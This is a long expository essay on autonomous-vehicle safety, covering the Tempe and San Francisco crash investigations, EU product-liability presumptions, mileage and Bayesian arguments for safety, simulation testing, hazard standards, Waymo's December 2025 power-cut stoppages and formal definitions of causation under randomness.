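In both accidents the recordings showed the order of events to within fractions of a second and the rules that the software had followed. They also ruled out broken parts, the kind of fault that classical analyses list first. The Tempe car reported no sensor or system failure, and Koopman notes that Exponent found no failed hardware or software in San Francisco. The faults were in the design and the data: a rule that discarded past positions, a poor method of locating someone close to the car, and a wrong label on a map.

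The Tempe recordings also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported events to Uber, but the tablet's data showed no interaction before the crash, and the streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a programme throughout the trip. The NTSB also compared Uber's figures for the car's movements with data from Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed.

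The log recorded how the software classified the woman, but not why the classification kept changing. At one point the NTSB attributes the failure to recognize her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere it describes the crosswalk as relevant only to predicting a pedestrian's path, and attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The log can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, which call for different repairs. If the missing crosswalk was responsible, engineers could change a rule, whereas a weakness in recognizing people with bicycles at night would require better perception software.

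The public evidence on the San Francisco accident is weaker, mainly because Cruise commissioned and paid for the analysis. The law firm did not interview regulators or other outsiders, and much of Exponent's account of how the software behaved is blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The central finding is still credible because it goes against Cruise's interest.

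The first recording to reach Cruise's staff was also misleading. Within minutes they had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan's collision and the Cruise car's impact but ended before the dragging. From this, the communications team drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. It had stopped for only 0.05 seconds before moving again and dragging her. An engineer worked out that she had been dragged at 3:45 the next morning, using data held by the remote assistance centre. The full 45-second video had been available since 2:14, but the system sent no notification until 6:28, according to the law firm's report in the Cruise filing.

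The videos and logs do not show which of the woman's injuries came from the Nissan, the Cruise car's first impact, its wheel or the dragging. Blood and skin on the road two or three car lengths behind where the car stopped are consistent with injury during the dragging, but they do not show how badly she would have been hurt without it. A court has to separate these causes to decide who pays for which injuries, but an engineer can work on preventing the next accident without doing so.

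### When a claimant cannot prove the cause

Both companies held the recordings that mattered most. Someone who sues a manufacturer normally has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult without the car's data. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is meant to reduce this disadvantage. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but in principle they still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link.

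Under Article 9, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters for driving logs. A defendant who needs evidence from the claimant can request it in a similar way.

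Article 10 tells courts when to presume what the claimant cannot fully prove:

- They presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- They presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
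- They presume the defect, the link or both if proving them remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions and can also dispute that the claimant's difficulties are excessive. The Directive's preamble gives an example of such difficulties: having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

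Suppose an accident like the one in San Francisco happens in Europe under these rules. If the court finds that driving on with a person under the car is a defect, it presumes that the defect caused the injuries from dragging, because such injuries are typical of it. The manufacturer then has to show that the other car or the first impact had already caused them. Under Article 13, the other driver's part in the accident does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the victim's own fault can.

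A claimant would have a harder case after an accident like the one in Tempe. If the company refused to hand over the log, the court would presume a defect, but the claimant would still need one of the other two presumptions to establish that the defect caused the death. The company could also blame its distracted operator. That would probably not help it much, because a defect can be a cause even when an attentive human would have compensated for it.

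The Directive does not say how probable "likely" is. The parcel robot collides 22 times as often with a dead sensor as with a working one. If the dead sensor never prevents a collision, it causes about 21 of every 22 that happen while it is dead, which should satisfy any court. But a fault that raises the rate from 10 collisions in a thousand to 15 causes only a third of them. A court that takes "likely" to mean "more likely than not" would then refuse the presumption to every victim, including the one in three whom the fault harmed. In the case of the dead sensor, the same court would make the manufacturer pay for all 22 collisions, including the one that would have happened anyway.

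The best argument for the presumptions is that the manufacturer has the log, the software and the engineers, so it can investigate at a fraction of what it would cost an injured pedestrian. Without the presumptions, a company would also benefit from building a system that nobody outside it can understand. The main argument against them is that even a manufacturer that is in the right may be unable to rebut them. To show that its defect made no difference, the company needs a counterfactual run, and if the software is non-deterministic, repeated runs may give different answers. Courts in different countries may also interpret "excessively difficult" differently. Disclosure is expensive too, and it could expose valuable designs despite the protection for trade secrets.

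Under Article 11, manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. They would not meet that test by showing that their own staff thought an accident was far-fetched.

Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never recorded the positions of nearby objects has none to disclose. Missing records would probably help the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult, and would leave the company with little evidence for a rebuttal. This gives a manufacturer good reason to record more if it trusts its software, but one that expects the log to hurt its case may still prefer to record less.

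## How many miles it takes to show that a self-driving car is safe

Investigators worked out how the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco happened, but two crashes are too few to give a good estimate of how often such cars crash. The crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. This method works badly for deaths because they are so rare. In 2013, traffic on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 7,000 years to cover the average distance between deaths.

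### Driving without a death

Suppose a car kills someone with probability F in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−nF) when F is small. To show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, a tester chooses n so that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

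e^(−nF) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

This figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) points out that 10,000 cars would take about six weeks.

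The rule works for any rare event, including rare outputs of a language model. The number of trials needed without a failure is about three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out, so more common events require far fewer trials. Kalra and Paddock calculate 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

Even a very safe car can easily fail this test. At the human fatality rate, a car would kill three people on average in 275 million miles. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After one death, the tester needs 435 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after three deaths, 711 million.

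Proving a modest improvement takes many more miles. If a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it must drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving at 95% confidence that it is safer at all. For a fleet that is 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles. Their other figure for the 20% case, 5 billion miles, gives only an even chance of proving the difference.

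*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and similar ones use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula above. It hardly affects the 5 billion, because a fleet would average about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to be fairly accurate. Human driving also changes, which is a bigger difficulty. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched human drivers that year would have been much more dangerous than human drivers in 2013.

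### What the fleets have driven

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the zero-death calculation.

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages. The intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent and the human crash rate were known exactly.

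| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Differences this large cannot be due to chance, but they could come from a poor comparison. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Even without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate.

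The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Until federal rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The interval, calculated by the same method as in the table, is 59% to 75%, but it doesn't include the researchers' uncertainty about which crashes a person would report.

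The results by city differ much more. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. This weighting may explain some of the gap, because crash rates are generally higher in dense districts.

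Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than that group and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so newer cars explain little of its advantage. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter test, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

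For other companies, even the basic crash rate is unknown. IIHS notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. This can show that an unusual share of a company's crashes happen at junctions, but not whether its crash rate is high or low.

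Waymo says it has not driven enough to test its rate of fatal crashes, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries, so the 95% reduction in that category is weaker evidence about deaths than it looks. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have killed about three people in 271.3 million miles. If all three of Waymo's crashes in the category were fatal, its death rate would be about the same as the national rate. If none was, it would have almost passed the zero-death test. The national rate is only a rough standard because it includes motorways and motorcycles.

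If a company avoided 95% of the most serious crashes, it would cause as many deaths as before only if its remaining serious crashes were about twenty times as likely to kill as human drivers' serious crashes. That would be surprising, so the injury figures make a lower death rate likely. But this conclusion assumes a relationship between injuries and deaths that the cars have not yet driven enough miles to test.

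### What a crash count leaves out

The formula assumes that the car's software and hardware stay the same for every mile. Waymo pools the crashes of all its versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part, and it points out that researchers did the same when they assessed emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to find out whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but it reveals little about a version that Waymo installed last week. If a fleet drives 3 million miles a week on a new version that is ten times as deadly as human drivers, it will take three weeks, on average, for that version to kill someone.

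A company that restarted its mile count after every software update would never finish. If it kept the old count, it would be relying on miles driven by different software. Deep Space 1's managers avoided this problem by not sending their untested patch.

Cities also differ. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles, which its website shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and driving more miles in Phoenix wouldn't show how the cars would handle it.

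Rare events are a harder problem. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation in which the software makes a fatal mistake, and each occurs once per 100 billion miles. Together they would cause one death per 100 million miles, about the same rate as human drivers. In 275 million miles, the fleet would encounter two or three of them. Even if engineers fixed the software perfectly after each death, they would remove only about 0.3% of the danger.

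### The power cut of December 2025

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars met dark traffic lights all over the city within a few hours.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the power cut, explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and "in some cases" the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service. It attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark lights.

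SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they once waited 53 minutes.

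SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) instead reports that Waymo's own data showed nearly 1,600 *stoppages* of two minutes or more. The count of stoppages is more plausible, since Waymo has only about 3,000 cars nationwide and one car can stop several times.

These numbers support Waymo's explanation of the mechanism, but "some cases" understates how common long stoppages were. There was about one for every four or five dark junctions that its cars crossed. Some stoppages may not have begun with a request, because a waiting car also held up the cars behind it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".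 That phrase fits the three instances but leaves out a 40-minute delay to an ambulance. At the city's hearing in March, Waymo apologized for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

A rough calculation shows how the backlog can arise. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that 70 remote operators serve the whole fleet. The other figures here are invented. Suppose each request takes an operator one minute, so the operators can answer 70 a minute. If other cities send 20 a minute, the operators can answer 50 a minute from San Francisco. The city's 800 cars send far fewer than that on an ordinary day. During the power cut, every moving car sends a request every ten minutes, which adds up to 80 a minute, and the queue grows.

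The queue stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that the rest send no more than 50 requests a minute. At that point, 500 cars are moving and 300 are standing still, each waiting six minutes for an answer, although nothing in any of the cars has broken. Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman, who analysed the Cruise accident, as calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

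An analyst could easily have missed this by treating each car separately. A car gets stuck if it needs help *and* no help is available, which a fault tree would show as an AND gate. If a car needs help at one dark junction in ten, and an operator is unavailable for one request in a thousand, multiplying gives a stuck car at one dark junction in 10,000. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at once, and their requests make the operators unavailable. The probability that no operator is available may then be close to one, which would mean a stuck car at about one dark junction in ten.

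Earlier experience was misleading for the same reason. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked during smaller power cuts. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars had little trouble early that Saturday, and that requests built up towards evening. The queue stays short as long as the operators can keep up with requests, so a record of short queues doesn't show how close they are to their limit.

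Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Statistically, the 1,600 stoppages in the power cut are closer to one event than to 1,600. Dividing them by the miles driven would give a rate that looks precise but would not help predict the next power cut. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from about one fortieth of the observed frequency to nearly six times that frequency. Crash statistics also leave out most of the harm. They would include a driver who ran into a stationary Waymo, but not a patient in a delayed ambulance.

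### Adding earlier evidence to the miles

If nobody can drive enough test miles, one option is to count other evidence as well. Zhao, Salako and colleagues do this with *conservative Bayesian inference* in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns probabilities across all possible death rates before testing, then updates them with the results. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when there are hardly any deaths in the data, the choice of distribution can determine the conclusion.

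Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for much less. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car has reached its engineering goal, a death rate one hundredth of that for human drivers. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre can always burst. Many distributions fit both statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least support to the claim under test.

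For the claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, and with no deaths so far, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car only slightly worse than human drivers is the hardest kind of bad car to expose by driving. With G for the goal and F for the human rate, the confidence after n miles without a death is:

0.9 e^(−nG) / [0.9 e^(−nG) + 0.1 e^(−nF)]

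This reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the goal, it takes 476 million miles. (The two kinds of confidence differ. RAND's 95% means that a car no safer than human drivers would fail the test at least 95% of the time, while the Bayesian 95% is a probability that the car is safe.)

The saving in miles is modest, because an assessor who is 90% sure that the car is a hundred times as safe as human drivers is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as they are. Driving the 69 million miles raises that confidence from 90% to 95%. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the initial 90%, which Zhao and colleagues would justify with simulations, simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify, and the record of similar systems. Very few similar systems have a long enough record.

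By the same reasoning, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because the worst case now puts the 90% on a car that kills once in 10¹⁵ miles, which would almost never have produced the death. If the assessor instead assumed that no car could do better than the goal itself, about 500 million miles would be enough. The requirement therefore changes by a factor of three depending on how safe the assessor assumes a car could possibly be, which nobody can measure.

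The method is most useful for updates and new cities, because the assessor must state how much of the old record still applies. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That is more than the 69 million needed by a car with no record, because the calculation for that car began with 90% confidence that it met the goal, and the assessor has made no such direct claim about the second city.

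### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator can run dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. The crash rate it then produces is much too high, but it is possible to correct it if the tester knows how much more often each situation occurred. This is *importance sampling*. If P(x) is the probability of a situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator, each crash counts as P(x)/q(x) of a crash:

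crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all simulated tests that end in a crash

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one real journey out of 10,000, and the car crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 500,000 journeys. A tester makes the simulated drivers cut in on one journey in ten and runs 10,000 journeys. About 1,000 include a sharp cut-in, and about 20 end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. The estimate is therefore 20 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one in 500,000, which matches the true rate. Without the extra cut-ins, 10,000 journeys would probably have produced no crash at all.

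In real traffic, the tester doesn't know in advance which manoeuvres are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* applied an adaptive form of the method to a complete driving system in 2018. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained a neural network to choose the manoeuvres. The surrounding cars behave normally most of the time, but at selected moments the network makes one of them drive aggressively. Because uneventful driving would otherwise make up nearly all the training data, the researchers trained the network only on the critical moments, which meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps in one training problem.

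On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the tests with aggressive traffic. After weighting, this agreed with the rate in normal traffic, about one crash in 6 million tests. A typical crash in aggressive traffic therefore counted as roughly 1/20,000 of a crash in normal traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million. At a simulated roundabout, it took 3,760 instead of 8.9 million.

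The researchers ran 234 million ordinary tests to check the weighting, and the comparison with normal traffic is strong evidence that it works. But Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean only that the estimate agrees with their model of normal traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be half the true rate. If the model contains no dark traffic lights, P(x) is zero for all of them, and the search will never include one.

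The weights can also make the estimate unreliable if the network rarely produces a dangerous situation that is common in real traffic. Most sets of tests will contain no crash of that kind and give a rate that is too low, while an occasional set will contain one with a huge weight. A tester who sees only one of the low results can't tell from its narrow confidence interval that the rate is too low.

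Members of the same group have since tested a newer version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one crash per 330 miles, about a thousand times the human rate. A few thousand miles of ordinary driving would be enough to show that such a car is unsafe, so the search was more useful for finding unsafe situations that the researchers had not known about.

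### Sorting situations by how common they are

Car makers have long dealt with rare situations without measuring each one's probability. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate every hazardous event on three scales. *Severity* runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries, and *controllability* up to C3, for events that drivers can hardly ever control. *Exposure* describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Situations that take up more than 10% of driving time are class E4, those between 1% and 10% are E3, those below 1% are E2, and very rare ones are E1.

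The three ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D, the strictest. Losing the brakes at speed on a busy road rates S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. With the same severity and controllability but an exposure of E1, the level drops to A.

The standard also sets numerical targets for hardware. At level D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 10⁸ hours, or 2.5 billion miles at 25 mph. Engineers can calculate how often this will happen from the failure rates of the parts, as they would for the amplifiers in the nuclear handbook. For software, the standard prescribes development and testing methods instead, since nobody has comparable failure rates for it.

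Exposure classes are easy to use because an engineer only needs to get the order of magnitude right. But they describe the exposure of a single car. An engineer would rate a city-wide power cut E1 because it is very rare for any given car, and the rating would be the same whether the power cut affected one car or eight hundred at once.

ISO 26262 would not cover the power cut in any case, because nothing malfunctioned. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers cars that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. The software in the Tempe accident also fits this description. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the design. They look for unknown hazards by running varied simulations, doing long road tests and monitoring cars in service, and once they find one they can treat it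 as known.

It is hard to decide when to stop searching, but an estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good helps. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of events. If a company has recorded 200 near misses, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind, about 15% of future near misses will be of kinds it has never seen. The estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, and it doesn't measure how bad the new kinds will be. Before December 2025, for example, a large power cut would have been one of the kinds not yet recorded.

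### Hazard analysis without probabilities

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that the probabilities of software and design errors are usually unavailable, and that an invented number is worse than none because people trust it. She also argues that many accidents happen even though every component works as specified, so adding up component failures will miss them. Her method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), uses no probabilities.

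The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organizations as well as machines. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each of these might happen and writes requirements to prevent them.

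In Waymo's service, one such command is the remote operator's confirmation that a car may cross. If it comes too late, the car is left standing in the junction. The analyst then looks for possible causes of the delay, and an obvious one is too many requests at once. The analyst can identify this cause without knowing how often San Francisco loses power. The analysis might also have led to a requirement that a car waiting for an answer must first move out of the way. However, the right question is easy to find in hindsight, and an analyst working in 2024 would have had hundreds of other late, early and missing commands to consider.

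One argument for putting numbers on risk is that a company cannot remove every hazard on a long list and has to choose which ones to spend money on. Analysts who use STPA can rank hazards by the severity of the loss, but nearly any hazard on the road can cause a death, so severity does little to separate them. A regulator deciding whether driverless cars may replace human drivers also needs some comparison of how many people each would kill.

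Numbers matter most when reducing one hazard increases another. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests mean fewer stranded cars, but Waymo introduced the checks out of caution, and a car that skips one may drive into a junction when it shouldn't. STPA can identify both dangers, but it provides no way to weigh them against each other. If the checks prevent one collision per million dark junctions, they almost certainly prevented none that Saturday, but if they prevent one per 1,000, they prevented about seven, which might justify a great deal of congestion.

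Leveson's followers can reasonably answer that a better design would avoid the choice, for example by having the car wait at the kerb. It is good practice to look for such designs before calculating anything, and her method is well suited to finding them. But kerb space is also limited, and Waymo would still have to decide how many remote operators to keep ready for a power cut that might come once in ten years. Even a rough range for how often such a power cut happens and how much harm it does would be a better basis for that decision than a list of hazards alone.

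## What it means to say that one random decision caused a failure

Even a precise crash rate does not identify the cause of a particular crash. The investigators in Tempe and San Francisco relied on the but-for test, considering whether the failure would still have happened if one thing had been different. This test has known weaknesses even when nothing is random, and randomness adds another because a repeat of the run could end differently by luck alone.

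### Backup causes and joint causes

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw broke the bottle, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if she hadn't thrown. Similarly, if a robot has two planners that share a mistake and one sends it into a wall, that planner's decision fails the test because the other would have sent it there too.

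The test also fails when two causes occur together and each is enough to produce the outcome alone. If an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, removing either one doesn't prevent the fire. The same is true of the three rules that kept Uber's car from braking effectively in Tempe.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015. The definition starts from a *causal model*, M, which contains an equation for each variable, such as "the bottle shatters if either rock hits it". The *context*, u, is whatever the equations don't explain, such as the children's decisions to throw. The context and the equations together determine everything that happens.

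In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an event φ if it meets three conditions:

1. Both happened: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and φ.
2. There is another value x′, and a set of other variables W with actual values w, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and W had stayed at w: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

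The sign ⊨ means "it is true in this model and context that", the brackets contain the values the analyst sets, and ¬ means "not". X can stand for several variables at once. If W is empty, condition 2 is the ordinary but-for test.

In Suzy's case, the model needs a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. If the analyst freezes that variable at its actual value, "does not hit," and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whatever else the analyst freezes. In the forest example, the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is part of it. The same is true of Uber's three rules in a model that contains only those rules and the impact.

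Earlier versions also let the analyst set W to values it never had, which gave some odd results. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the prisoner's death, because the loading would have made a difference if B had fired and C had not.

Some answers still depend on how detailed the model is. If the analyst adds variables that record whether the fire started from the match alone, the lightning alone or both, the match and the lightning become separate causes. Halpern considers this a strength, since an analyst who adds such variables presumably cares how the fire started. He also admits that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one.

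### One failure, two success rates

The definition assumes that the context is known. For a random decision, the context includes the random draws, which logs often omit. Many sets of draws may fit the same log, and the decision may be a cause under only some of them. An investigator can then determine at most the probability that the decision was a cause.

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.3 after its original action and 0.7 after a corrected one. It took the original action and failed. To find the probability that the correction would have saved this run, imagine 100 runs, each with its own luck, which determines how the run ends after either action. There are four kinds of run, and their numbers have to match the two success rates. If x runs succeed either way, then:

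- 30 − x succeed only with the original action, because 30 succeed with it in total.
- 70 − x succeed only with the correction, because 70 succeed with it in total.
- The remaining x fail either way.

None of these numbers can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 30. The correction prevents 70 − x of the 70 failures that occur with the original action, a share of (70 − x)/70. This share ranges from 40/70, or about 0.57, when x is 30, to 1 when x is 0.

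| Runs out of 100 | Correction never does harm | Fresh luck on the repeat | Correction saves every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Succeed only with the correction | 40 | 49 | 70 |
| Succeed only with the original action | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Fail either way | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Share of failed runs saved | 0.57 | 0.70 | 1 |

In the middle column, the repeat makes new, independent random draws, so it succeeds 70% of the time whether or not the original run did. In the right-hand column, the correction makes every failed run succeed and every successful run fail.

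All three columns have the same success rates. A million more tests would measure 0.3 and 0.7 very precisely but wouldn't show which column is right, because each test shows how a run ends after only one of the two actions. The success rates alone therefore can't determine what caused a single failure. They are enough to decide whether to install the correction, since that depends only on how many future runs succeed.

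In software, engineers who have logged the seed can partly avoid this problem by replaying the run with the same random numbers and the corrected action. But if the corrected action uses one more random number than the original, every later number shifts by one place, and the rest of the replay is in effect a new random run.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general formula. They call the quantity the *probability of necessity*, PN. With f for failure, s for success, o for the original action and c for the corrected one:

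max[0, P(f | o) − P(f | c)] / P(f | o) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(f | o), P(s | c)] / P(f | o)

Here the lower limit is (0.7 − 0.3)/0.7 ≈ 0.57 and the upper limit is 0.7/0.7 = 1. Narrowing this range requires more data or assumptions. Under *monotonicity*, the assumption that the correction never turns a success into a failure, PN equals the lower limit.

The range is narrow when the failure hardly ever happens without the fault. The parcel robot collides on 2.2% of missions with a dead sensor and 0.1% with a working one, so the probability that the dead sensor was necessary for a given collision is between 0.95 and 1. If a fault instead raises the rate from 10 collisions in a thousand missions to 15, it could be necessary for between a third and all of the collisions that occur with the fault. A court that takes one third as the exact share assumes that the fault never prevents a collision.

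The formula also assumes that the agent did not choose the original action more often on difficult tasks. If it did, that action will look more harmful in the logs than it was. Engineers can avoid this by assigning the two actions at random in an experiment.

### Narrowing the range with more knowledge

Information about the particular run can narrow the limits a great deal. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits from other measurements made in the same studies. Suppose half the agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the original action succeeds 60% of the time and the corrected one always succeeds. On hard tasks, the original action never succeeds and the corrected one succeeds 40% of the time. The overall success rates are still 0.3 for the original action and 0.7 for the corrected one.

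The correction would then have saved every failed run on an easy task and exactly 40% of failed runs on hard tasks. That 40% lies outside the range of 57% to 100% because the range applies to a failed run about which nothing else is known. Real measurements rarely separate runs this cleanly, but even a rough record of difficulty will often be more useful than another thousand repeats.

Knowing only some of the influences between variables can also tighten the limits, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026). *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives limits for actions and outcomes with more than two possible values, which most robots and software agents need.

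### Reusing the luck of the observed run

A different approach is to assume a particular mechanism for the luck. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, do this for a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Their method works as follows:

1. Give every possible outcome a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score happens. With this distribution, each outcome wins exactly as often as its probability requires.
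2. Take the outcome that was observed and draw random numbers that would have made it win.
3. Keep those random numbers, replace the probabilities with those of the changed action, and see which outcome wins now.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and count the results.

In the agent's failed run, the random draws might have been 0.2 for success and 0.5 for failure. With the original action, success scores ln 0.3 + 0.2 = −1.00 and failure scores ln 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.14, so the run fails, as observed. With the correction, success scores −0.16 and failure scores −0.70, so the run succeeds. If the draws had been −0.5 for success and 1.5 for failure, the run would have failed with either action. Over many draws, the correction turns 57% of the failed runs into successes.

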